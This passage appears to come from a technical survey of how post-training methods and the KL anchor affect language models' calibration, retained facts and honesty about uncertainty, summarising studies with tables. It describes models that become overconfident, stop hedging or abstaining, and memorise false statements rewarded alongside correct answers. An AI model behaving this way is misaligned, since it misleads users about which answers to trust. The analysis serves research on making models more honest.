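| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

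Temperature scaling, which fits one number after training, removed between 42% and 60% of the calibration error on the same exams, so a large part of the damage was general sharpening of the probabilities. It was less dependable on ARC, where it removed 74% of the error for Vicuna but only 12% for OLMo. Fine-tuning did better overall, though not on ARC for Llama or Vicuna.

The ranking also depends on the metric. The ECE in the table covers only the option to which each model gives the highest probability. When Xiao and colleagues checked the probabilities of all four options on the same exams, temperature scaling had the lower error for all four models.

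Fine-tuning did not seem to undo what preference training had achieved. GPT-4 preferred the repaired model's responses to the original model's between 46% and 62% of the time, and accuracy on both sets of exams rose slightly.

More supervised training can raise accuracy but worsen calibration. Xiao and colleagues define a threshold as the highest accuracy a perfectly calibrated model can reach. A model below it can become calibrated without losing accuracy, but beyond it there is a trade-off. When they also trained the models to predict the text of the questions and added the ECE term, Llama's accuracy on the same exams rose from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090 instead of 0.024. Accuracy on ARC rose by less than two points, so much of what the model learned was probably specific to those exams. The same training without the ECE term produced high accuracy and poor calibration, while training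 with the ECE term alone moved the model towards random guessing, which is useless even though it is almost perfectly calibrated at 25%.

Calibration can be repaired because overconfident models often still give higher confidence to the answers that are more likely to be correct. Xie and colleagues sorted Qwen3's answers on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, into ten equal groups by confidence. Before any repair, the average confidence of the top eight groups rounded to 1.000. Accuracy still rose from 65% in the lowest of those eight to 97% in the highest, so confidence differences too small to show after rounding still tracked accuracy.

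Some training does damage this ranking. After DPO, the AUROC of Qwen3's yes-or-no judgements about its own mathematics fell from 0.773 to 0.629. Temperature scaling can't reverse that drop, because it doesn't change the order of the judgements. SFT from the same starting point raised the AUROC to 0.897, but it used labelled examples of right and wrong solutions.

Two recent methods need no labels because they use another model as a guide. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a strong but miscalibrated model's outputs using a weaker, better-calibrated one. In tests with three families of 8-billion-parameter models, this cut the ECE by more than 40% on common multiple-choice benchmarks. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the model's own pretrained version as the guide and leaves the post-trained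 parameters unchanged. This requires access to the pretrained version, but Xiao and colleagues note that in many practical cases only the final model is available.

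## Does the anchor preserve factual knowledge?

Reinforcement learning usually preserves most of a model's factual knowledge, but the KL penalty does not seem to be the main reason. Models trained without the penalty mostly forget as little as models trained with it, and in the only experiment on the question, a weak penalty barely slowed the learning of new falsehoods. Training on the model's own samples and mixing in some of the original pretraining text both seem to protect earlier abilities better than the penalty does.

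### Three ways to lose a fact

Training can erase a fact from the model's parameters. It can also leave the fact stored but stop the model from producing it, for example by making answers shorter or changing how the model interprets a question. And it can teach the model a falsehood, with or without erasing the correct fact.

A lower benchmark score does not show whether a model has lost a fact or just isn't expressing it. One way to find out is to try to recover the fact. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which a little retraining or a carefully chosen prompt restored abilities that models seemed to have forgotten. New falsehoods are even easier to miss, because a model's accuracy can rise while it learns them.

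### A larger β or more pretraining text?

OpenAI's first RLHF runs for InstructGPT lowered the model's scores on DROP and SQuAD, two tests of reading comprehension. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* compares two remedies on a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

One attempted fix was a stronger KL penalty. OpenAI used the pretrained GPT-3 model as the reference instead of the usual SFT model, and raised β in steps to 2.0, 100 times the default. The scores did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply.

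The other remedy was the pretraining term. Alongside reinforcement learning, the model was also trained to predict the next token in randomly drawn pretraining text, with eight text examples for every answer it generated. A weight of 20 or more on this term restored the scores, and 27.8 worked well at every model size up to 175 billion parameters. The term lowered the reward somewhat but hardly changed human ratings.

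The result is from 2022 and a small model, but it is still informative because the reference in the β experiment was the pretrained model itself, which had the abilities that training had damaged. The likely explanation is that the penalty covers only the training prompts and the trained model's current answers, whereas the pretraining term covers a random sample of the original text. Rehearsal on stored correct answers probably helped Li and colleagues' SQL models for a similar reason.

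DROP and SQuAD are an imperfect test of factual knowledge, though, because they supply a passage that contains the answer. A lower score on them suggests worse reading or a different answer format more than a missing fact. On TruthfulQA, which does test what a model believes about the world, the pretraining term did harm. The table gives the percentage of answers that were true:

| Model size | GPT-3 | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
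|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 31.2 | 54.6 | 29.7 |
| 6 billion | 22.0 | 58.6 | 47.6 |
| 175 billion | 28.4 | 75.5 | 71.2 |

The added text reduced truthfulness at every model size, and in the smallest model it cancelled the whole gain from RLHF. This is probably because web text contains popular misconceptions as well as facts, and training on it preserves both.

### Does drift predict forgetting?

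Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that how much a model forgets depends on how far it drifts from the original model, whatever the training method. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, either with SFT or with GRPO and no KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings and tested the resulting models on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. The GRPO models improved on the new task with almost no loss on the benchmarks. The better the SFT models did on the new task, the more they lost on the benchmarks.

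To find out what predicts forgetting, they used a small image classifier that they could train hundreds of times. They first trained it a little on two tasks, telling even digits from odd ones and naming items of clothing, and then trained it further on the digits alone. For an even digit, any even number counted as correct, so many different models could score perfectly. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on clothing.

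The forward KL from the original model, measured on the new task's prompts, predicted forgetting best, explaining 96% of the variation. The reverse KL, which the anchor penalises, explained 93%, while measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained at most 58%. In the language models, the forward KL explained 71%. So the anchor penalises a quantity that predicts forgetting nearly as well as the best predictor, and it does so on the same prompts.

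A correlation like this could arise because large training steps cause both drift and forgetting. To test whether drift itself matters, Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train a network on ideal labels. For each image, they kept only the labels with the right parity, in the proportions the original network gave them, which is the smallest change that makes all the answers correct. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. When they instead used SFT to train a network on the outputs of one trained by reinforcement learning, the two networks forgot roughly the same amount. The distribution a model learns therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm used to train it, at least in this small setting.

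Chen and colleagues found a looser relationship. They trained models on instruction following, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. They then measured the average drop on the other tasks, which included competition mathematics and two safety tests, and estimated the forward KL from the original model on 100 evaluation examples. In the table, "self-SFT" is supervised training on the original model's own correct answers, "SFT" uses answers from a much larger model, and GRPO has a β of 0.05. Each cell gives the KL in nats, then the drop in percentage points.

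| Model and training task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
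| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

GRPO has the lowest KL and the smallest drop in every row, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. But between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger KL had the smaller drop in four of the six rows. The overall correlation was 0.52, so a straight line through the points explains about 27% of the variation.

Differences in scale probably explain part of the disagreement. Llama drifted by 70.6 nats on Countdown with GRPO and forgot nothing, while Qwen drifted by 3.0 nats on MMLU with self-SFT and lost 14 points. A single correlation across all the tasks mixes these scales, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' closest fit comes from one task. Drift can be a fair guide for comparing runs on the same task, but no single drift threshold is safe for every task.

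Neither study isolates factual knowledge. Both average over several abilities, and facts are only a part of the mix.

### Staying close without a penalty

Shenfeld and colleagues' GRPO models stayed close to the original model without any KL penalty. They attribute this to on-policy training, in which the model learns from answers it has just generated and so can only reinforce what it already sometimes does.

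In the earlier mathematics problem, a model uses one correct method in 9% of samples and another in 1%. If it learns only from its own correct samples, its target is a 90–10 split between the two methods. This target has a reverse KL of 2.30 nats from the original model, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. If it learns instead from a teacher that always uses the rarer method, the reverse KL of its target is ln(1/0.01), or 4.61 nats.

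Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, on-policy training with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the perfectly accurate model closest to the original. Neural networks do not generally meet these conditions, and even small gradient steps violate them. In the three-outcome calculation described earlier, training favours the more common method. At 99% accuracy, the trained model is 2.31 nats from the original, while an equally accurate model that had kept the 9-to-1 ratio would be 2.22 nats away. On-policy training therefore tends towards the closest solution but does not quite reach it.

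To test whether on-policy data is responsible, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. Models trained with GRPO, or with a simpler method that learns only from the model's own correct answers, drifted little and forgot little. Models trained with SFT, or with SimPO, which learns from fixed pairs of good and bad answers, drifted further for the same gain and forgot more. Learning from bad answers does not explain the difference, because GRPO and SimPO both do it.

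A benchmark score can fall for superficial reasons, such as a changed answer format, so they also compared how the original and trained models internally represent random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means no change, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and an equally accurate SFT model scored 0.56. This suggests that SFT changed more than the format, but it doesn't show which facts, if any, were erased.

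Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with the anchor (β = 0.05) and without it. The balance between learning and forgetting was similar in both, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. The source of the training data mattered much more. When Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU, SFT lowered its average on the other tasks by 38.5 points, while GRPO raised it by 0.2. When the model generated new training answers at the start of each epoch, SFT caused little forgetting, so the answers need not come from the latest version of the model to limit forgetting.

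This protection has a limit. Chen and colleagues ran a simulation that represented a model's outputs as a curve with two humps, one for old skills and one for its current attempts at a new task. Reinforcement learning moved the second hump to the target and left the first almost intact, while SFT took some probability from the old skills. When the target was much further away, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting.

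### DPO and GRPO on a wider set of tests

DPO forgets little, and on-policy data cannot explain this because DPO trains on fixed pairs of answers. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck et al., 2026) compared DPO with SFT on seven chat models of 4 to 80 billion parameters, using legal or medical training data. Its 28 benchmarks cover what a model can do, how it behaves by default and how reliably it follows instructions. With the amount of data, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size matched, SFT lowered the average score by 12.66% and DPO by 2.71%.

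DPO, with a β of 0.1, largely preserved scores on the knowledge and skills tests. In the legal experiments, SFT lowered these scores by 4.3% for Llama and 11.3% for Gemma, while Qwen's were stable. Most of the decline came from mathematics and programming, so the evidence for a loss of factual knowledge is weaker than the totals suggest.

Thede and colleagues trained three models on legal data with GRPO, and the average score fell by about 4%, close to the drop with DPO. Llama's ability to follow instructions and keep to a required format declined more than that of the other models.

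Thede and colleagues suggest that DPO and GRPO cause less forgetting because both keep the model near a reference. Chen and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty make this explanation doubtful for GRPO. It is more plausible for DPO, which has a reference in its loss. SimPO's loss has no reference, and models trained with SimPO forgot about as much as those trained with SFT in Shenfeld and colleagues' test. But the SimPO learning rates in that test were much higher than the usual DPO rate in *CapTrack*, and neither study tested DPO with only the reference removed.

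Some of the losses *CapTrack* reports seem to be in what the model expressed rather than what it stored. SFT reduced the share of relevant information that Llama's answers covered by 14.1%, but subsequent DPO raised coverage to 4.8% above its level before SFT. The preference pairs are unlikely to have taught the model that much information, so most of it was probably still stored. Ordinary knowledge tests can miss changes like these. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while its results on multilingual tests fell by 16.4%.

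Thede and colleagues also tried blending the weights of SFT models with the original weights. Blends closer to the original forgot less but had also learned less about law. A strong anchor is likely to reduce both forgetting and learning in the same way.

### Learning falsehoods from correct answers

RLVR can also teach a model false claims. The reward depends only on the final answer, but training makes the whole rewarded response more likely, including any false statements in the reasoning. A model might correctly name Mount Everest as the highest mountain after writing that it is in Arizona, and the reward would reinforce both claims.

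Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, measured how much of this a model retains. They trained six open models with GRPO on TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge, and QuALITY, which asks about particular stories and articles. The models had first been trained on those stories and articles in an extra round of pretraining. The main runs had no KL penalty. Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the reasoning behind correct answers contained a false statement.

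For each question, they took a response with a correct final answer and used GPT-4.1-mini to find a false statement in its reasoning, checking it against the story or a web search. GPT-4.1-mini then turned the statement into a multiple-choice question in which the falsehood was one option and the other three were plausible alternatives. They put this question to copies of the model saved at nine points in training. The memorisation score is

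m(h) = (average of a(M, h) over the copies saved after h appeared) − a(M_before, h)

Here h is the false statement, and a(M, h) is 1 if copy M picks h and 0 if not. M_before is the last copy saved before the model trained on h. If M_before does not pick h and four of the five later copies do, the score is 0.8. The average score over many false statements is the rise in the share of them that the model picks.

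That rise was 4.83 points for statements that training had reinforced and 0.17 for statements the models made about held-out questions. This difference rules out a general increase in certainty as the cause. When the false statement came from a response with a wrong final answer, the score was usually close to zero or negative, which suggests that the reward caused the rise.

Models that wrote a falsehood and then corrected it memorised it about as strongly as models that let it stand. The effect was also stronger on harder questions. GRPO scores each response relative to its group, so a single correct response in eight gets seven times the boost that each correct response gets when seven of the eight are right. Any falsehood in that response gets the same boost. After a second pass through the data, the models still retained most of what they had memorised.

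Atmakuru and Goyal also replaced one of the alternatives with "None of the above". After training had reinforced the falsehood, the share of questions on which the models chose this option fell by 7.23 points, while it barely changed for the held-out statements. "None of the above" was not always the right choice, because the alternatives sometimes included the truth. In a hand check of 200 TriviaQA questions in their original form, 39 had the truth among the alternatives. On those 39, the model chose the true answer 27 times before one pass of training and 15 times after it, while its choices of the falsehood rose from 8 to 14. The sample is small, but it suggests that a new falsehood can displace a fact the model had been able to recognise.

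Meanwhile, accuracy on the test questions rose by an average of 3.22 points on TriviaQA and 8.93 on QuALITY over two passes. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the models' knowledge had improved.

Picking a false option from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, so these scores do not measure how often users would see the falsehoods. But the probability of generating them in response to the original questions also rose sharply after the reinforcing update, which supports the multiple-choice result. On QuALITY, the models already picked 61% to 80% of the falsehoods before that update, so training mostly strengthened errors they tended to make.

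### What can one small coefficient show?

Atmakuru and Goyal repeated the QuALITY runs with a KL penalty at a β of 0.001, a common setting for GRPO. The table gives the memorisation scores in points:

| Model | Held-out statements | Reinforced, no penalty | Reinforced, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.89 | 5.85 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.24 | 6.14 | 5.34 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.58 | 5.52 | 5.01 |
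| Qwen3 30B | 0.56 | 4.44 | 4.58 |
| Olmo 3 7B | −0.02 | 5.11 | 4.61 |
| OLMoE 7B | 0.55 | 6.88 | 6.15 |

The penalty lowered memorisation by 0.52 points on average, or about 9%. Memorisation fell in five of the six models and rose slightly in the sixth, so the reduction may be real. Shuffling the order of the options changed the scores by only 0.13 points on average, but repeated training runs might vary by more than that.

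The experiment shows that developers should not expect this common setting to prevent the problem. But a β of 0.001 is close to having no anchor, so the result doesn't rule out that a stronger one would work. At that strength, a drift of 10 nats lowers the score by only 0.01, when a correct answer earns 1. *Echo Chamber* (2025) likewise found that PPO gave similar results with coefficients of 0.001 and 0 in models with 150 million parameters. Both settings moved the models towards a single answer format, but a high coefficient did not.

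A proper test of the anchor would train models with several values of β, up to 0.1 or higher, and compare how much they memorise when they reach the same accuracy on the questions. Otherwise, a strong penalty could appear to prevent memorisation only because it stops the model from learning anything.

### Why changing one fact costs so little

There is a reason to expect even a moderate anchor to do little here. Suppose that a false aside appears in 2% of a model's responses to some question, and training raises this to 10%. If nothing else changes, the divergence is

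0.10 · ln(0.10/0.02) + 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.98) ≈ 0.084 nats

The falsehood is now five times as common, but at a β of 0.1 the penalty is less than 0.01. The reward of 1 for correct answers that contain the falsehood easily outweighs the penalty.

Dropping a true answer can also incur only a small KL penalty. The penalty is smallest for the answers the reference model knew least well, so the anchor protects those the least. If the reference gives an answer with probability p and training removes it completely, leaving the other answers in proportion, the reverse KL is ln(1/(1 − p)). That is 4.6 nats for a fact the reference gets right 99% of the time and 0.22 nats for an obscure fact it gets right 20% of the time.

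These penalties apply only when a training prompt asks about the fact. As with the medical prompts in the earlier example, a fact that few prompts mention barely affects the average drift, and one that no prompt mentions doesn't affect it at all. InstructGPT's pretraining term can still protect such a fact if the sampled pretraining text mentions it.

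## Does the anchor keep a model honest about what it does not know?

There is little evidence that the anchor keeps a model honest about what it does not know. Training can remove a hedge or an "I don't know" by changing a few words, which adds very little KL divergence, and many reward functions score the changed answer higher. The reference model is also a poor standard of honesty, since even base models with well-calibrated probabilities are bad at stating their confidence. Rewarding models for stating their confidence honestly or abstaining correctly has worked much better, including in runs with no anchor.

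### Why hedges are easy to lose

Suppose a reference model begins half its answers to some type of question with "I think" and gives the other half as flat statements. If 60% of judges prefer the flat version, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. At a β of 0.1, the ideal model hedges only 1.7% of the time. The divergence is

0.983 · ln(0.983/0.5) + 0.017 · ln(0.017/0.5) ≈ 0.61 nats

The change raises the average reward by 0.20 and adds a penalty of 0.06. Dropping the hedge altogether would produce a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however long the answers are.

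When training removes hedges, the user may lose information about which answers to trust. Suppose that before training, hedged answers were right 50% of the time and flat statements 90%, so "I think" was a useful warning. After training, nearly all the answers are flat statements and 70% of them are right, but the user can't tell which.

The KL penalty protects a numerical confidence rating just as weakly, because changing "Confidence: 6" to "Confidence: 9" replaces a single token. A model can also stop abstaining with little divergence, even though a whole answer replaces each short refusal. If it gives the answers the reference would have given when not abstaining, only the decision to answer adds to the divergence. For a reference that abstains 30% of the time on a set of questions, never abstaining adds ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats.

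### Reward models that favour confident answers

The 60% of judges in this example are hypothetical, but Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a real bias of this kind in reward models. They took pairs of better and worse responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added a line to each response stating a confidence from 0 to 10. They then gave the reward model two copies of the same response, one with a random confidence from 7 to 10 and one with a confidence from 0 to 3. The reward model consistently preferred the more confident copy, whether the response was the better or the worse of its pair. When the better response stated low confidence and the worse one stated high confidence, the reward model chose the worse response much more often than it had without the added lines.

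The same researchers compared two SFT models with their preference-trained versions, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO. On common-sense questions, the SFT models' stated confidence was spread over the scale, while the preference-trained models' scores were mostly near the top. DPO's loss includes a reference model, so at least the DPO model had an anchor, and the anchor did not prevent the shift. The comparison doesn't show how much further the scores would have risen with a weaker anchor.

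Both of the remedies that Leng and colleagues propose change the reward. One fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. With Llama 3 8B on school-level word problems, this lowered the ECE by 6.4 percentage points compared with ordinary PPO and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

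adjusted reward = r + 2 · (r − r̄) · (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the response without its confidence line, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A response that scores 1 above average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. Because the adjustment is linear in s, the highest reward always comes from stating 0% or 100%. The adjustment rewards a model for telling good responses from bad ones, but gives it no reason to state 70% when 70% is right.

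Both remedies nonetheless lowered calibration error in the two models tested. Asking the model to state its confidence during training while keeping the old reward model worked less well, so the change in reward seems to have mattered more than practice at stating it. These are 2024 results on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and newer reward models may be less biased.

### When guessing always pays

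RLVR's usual reward discourages abstention even more directly than judges' preferences do. A correct answer gets 1 and everything else gets 0, including "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right gets 0.05 on average, so guessing scores higher than abstaining.

The anchor does oppose the pressure to guess. If the model can control only whether it guesses, its odds of abstaining in the closed-form solution are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(−p/β), where p is the chance that a guess is right. If the reference abstains half the time on questions where p is 5%, the optimal model still abstains 38% of the time at a β of 0.1, but only 0.7% of the time at 0.01 and practically never at 0.001. If p is 30%, it abstains less than 5% of the time even at a β of 0.1. So a strong anchor could preserve abstention on questions the model is very unlikely to answer correctly, provided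 they are among the training prompts, but the weak anchors common in RLVR could not.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using PPO with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001). The prompts told the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. The researchers then tested the models on questions with no answer, such as word problems with a missing quantity or factual questions that nobody can settle. Refusals fell in every model on all three test sets. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

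A fall from 30% to 8% needs a divergence of only about 0.15 nats per question, which would lower the reward by 0.00015 at this β. But the penalty did not apply to these questions, because every training problem had an answer. Atmakuru and Goyal's models, trained without a penalty, likewise chose "None of the above" less often after GRPO reinforced their errors.

In a second set of runs, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for refusing to answer them. They did not change β or any other setting. The table gives percentages after training, first with ordinary problems only and then with the 10% mixture. The last two columns give accuracy on GSM8K, whose problems do have answers.

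| Model | Word problems refused: ordinary | Mixture | Factual questions refused: ordinary | Mixture | GSM8K accuracy: ordinary | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 81 | 1 | 94 | 90 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8 | 85 | 9 | 99 | 90 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 | 79 | 1 | 70 | 83 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0 | 4 | 16 | 35 | 80 | 80 |

With the anchor unchanged, a different mix of problems took three of the models from almost never refusing to refusing most of the time. The smallest model did the same only with a mixture of 30%. Accuracy usually fell by a few points, though it fell by ten on one competition test.

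The result has two weaknesses as evidence of honesty. First, all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the tests would not reveal whether the model had also begun to refuse ordinary factual questions, which is a real possibility given a refusal rate of 99%. Second, the reward teaches something narrower than admitting ignorance. If a problem has probability u of being unanswerable, and the model would solve it with probability p if it were answerable, refusing earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)p. With u at 10%, refusing earns more only when p is below about 11%. On a problem that clearly has an answer, refusing never earns more than answering, even if the model is very unlikely to solve it.

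### Abstention can disappear before reinforcement learning

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that many reported gains from RLVR hide a loss of reliability. As an illustration, they counted the factual questions that each of several models did not attempt. They also measured accuracy and the ECE of stated confidence on the questions that all the compared models attempted. The number of questions differs between model families, so the counts are comparable only within a family.

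| Model | Unattempted | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| 14B, SFT on reasoning | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| 32B, SFT on reasoning | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

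In the Qwen models, supervised training on written-out reasoning alone removed over 90% of abstentions. The models trained with reinforcement learning abstained about as rarely and were slightly better calibrated. If developers start reinforcement learning from a reasoning SFT model like these and use it as the reference, the anchor can at best preserve the few abstentions that remain.

A model can abstain less often and still become better calibrated. DeepSeek's R1 left 83% fewer questions unattempted than V3, yet its stated confidence was much closer to its accuracy. Its ECE was 18 points lower, and higher accuracy accounts for 7 of those points. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, the other 11 points must have come from lower stated confidence, which averaged about 77% for V3 and 66% for R1.

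Tu and colleagues count fewer unattempted questions as better, which is debatable. Models got only 10% to 17% of the newly attempted questions right, so most of the abstentions they gave up probably became wrong answers. None of these comparisons varies β, so they cannot show whether a stronger anchor would have preserved abstention in any of the models.

### Which confidence rose from 0.88 to 0.98?

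In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on competition mathematics, and its average confidence on problems from the 2024 AIME rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They trained without an anchor, setting the KL coefficient to zero, so the result does not show how well an anchor works.

The measure also appears to be the probability of the generated tokens, not confidence the model stated in writing. Alongside the rise, Ma and colleagues report that an overconfidence score (ECE counted only over groups where confidence exceeds accuracy) went from 0.312 to 0.362, which matches their results for token probabilities. They define token-based confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. For a long solution that product would be far below 0.88, so the plotted values are probably per-token averages. A high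 average means the model's wording has become predictable, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is right.

The results were more mixed when Ma and colleagues asked the model to state a confidence between 0 and 1 in its response. Averaged over five mathematics tests, GRPO raised accuracy from 46.4% to 57.4% and lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.435 to 0.372. But the AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532, barely better than chance, so stated confidence became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, even though the lower ECE by itself suggested a more honest model. The model's average stated confidence probably rose from about 90% to 95%, and the ECE improved only because accuracy rose more.

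### Stopping too soon at two values of β

The viewpoint experiment in *Where to Look* varies β and measures something close to abstention, because stopping in the wrong place resembles answering without knowing. GRPO made wrong stops more common, and a β of 0.05 preserved more of the model's caution than a β of 0.01, though far from all of it.

The reward in those runs gave the model little reason to be cautious. It was 1 for choosing the same action as an expert and 0.1 for any other action in the right format, so stopping in the wrong place received the same reward as a wrong turn. The researchers also tried a version of GRPO in which the model plays out whole episodes, with a reward of 1 for stopping at the target and −0.5 for stopping anywhere else. Under that reward, stopping is worthwhile only if the chance of being at the target is above one third.

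This second method used the weaker β of 0.01, and the trained model made no wrong stops. The SFT model it started from made none either, so training may only have preserved that behavior. But the researchers also applied the method to a model with no SFT on the task. That model rarely stopped, and always in the wrong place. After training, none of its stops were wrong. An anchor could not have supplied that skill, because the starting model lacked it.

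### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, apply the same idea to stated confidence. Their model writes an answer and a confidence q, and the reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The squared term is the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule like the log loss. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then p². With a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% earns 0.09 on average, while stating 100% earns −0.4. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving its likeliest answer.

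The log loss would not work in place of the Brier score, because its penalties are too large. A model that deliberately gave a wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. An honest answer would score above 0 only if its chance of being right was above about 65%. Damani and colleagues warn that rewarding calibration alone, with no term for correctness, also encourages deliberate wrong answers with zero confidence.

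The researchers trained the Qwen2.5 7B base model using GRPO with no KL penalty. The training questions came from HotpotQA, where the answer depends on combining two paragraphs, but the researchers had removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then tested the models on similar questions and on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The ECE and AUROC are for stated confidence.

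| Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary RLVR, the ECE equals the error rate in both halves of the table, so the model must have been stating a confidence near 100% on almost everything. Training with the Brier score nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, though it lowered accuracy by one point, and halved the base model's calibration error on the other tests.

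The reward improved calibration much more than the prompt did. Telling the ordinary RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis.

An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right. But its calibration improved because it moved far from the base model's stated confidence, which was off by 53 points on HotpotQA. A KL penalty toward the base model would have worked against that change.

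### Training confidence separately from the answer

Ma and colleagues found that the Brier reward can reduce accuracy. Their Qwen3 model solved 32.8% of the 2024 AIME problems when trained with it and 40.0% when trained with plain GRPO. They prove that, in an overconfident model whose confidence is higher on correct responses, the update that most improves accuracy also raises confidence, while the update that improves calibration lowers it. The two updates partly cancel when one reward covers both aims. Damani and colleagues saw almost no loss of accuracy on either training task, so the conflict must depend on the model or the material.

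To avoid it, Ma and colleagues reward the reasoning and answer tokens for correctness, as usual, and the stated-confidence tokens separately for being close to a target. The target is the average of the share of the group's attempts that were correct and the attempt's own score, which is 1 if it was correct and 0 if not. Averaged over the five mathematics tests, this method gave 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for the Brier reward. Separating the rewards therefore mainly helped accuracy.

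The confidence reward uses the absolute distance from this target, so it encourages overconfidence in the same way as the absolute penalty discussed earlier. If the model solves a problem in 70% of attempts and cannot tell which ones succeed, it earns the most reward on average by always stating 85% confidence.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, use the squared distance instead, and they also stop asking the model to write a number. They reserve two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and compare the probabilities the model gives them after its answer:

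confidence = π(high) / ( π(high) + π(low) )

The computed confidence can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but written numbers clustered on a few values in every model they checked, even before training, so right and wrong answers often came with the same figure. Sampling a written number also adds noise. If 70% would be right, a model that writes 60% half the time and 80% the other half adds 0.01 to its average squared error. The computed confidence doesn't have this noise, and training can adjust it directly by gradient descent instead of relying on rewards for sampled numbers.

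Fan and colleagues report that their method is more accurate and better calibrated than earlier methods on mathematics and programming, and better at deciding when to abstain. Neither their training objective nor Ma and colleagues' runs included a KL penalty. But the computed confidence is separate from the prose, so a user still reads an unqualified assertion unless the software displays the number or withholds low-confidence answers.

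### Scoring guesses in current models

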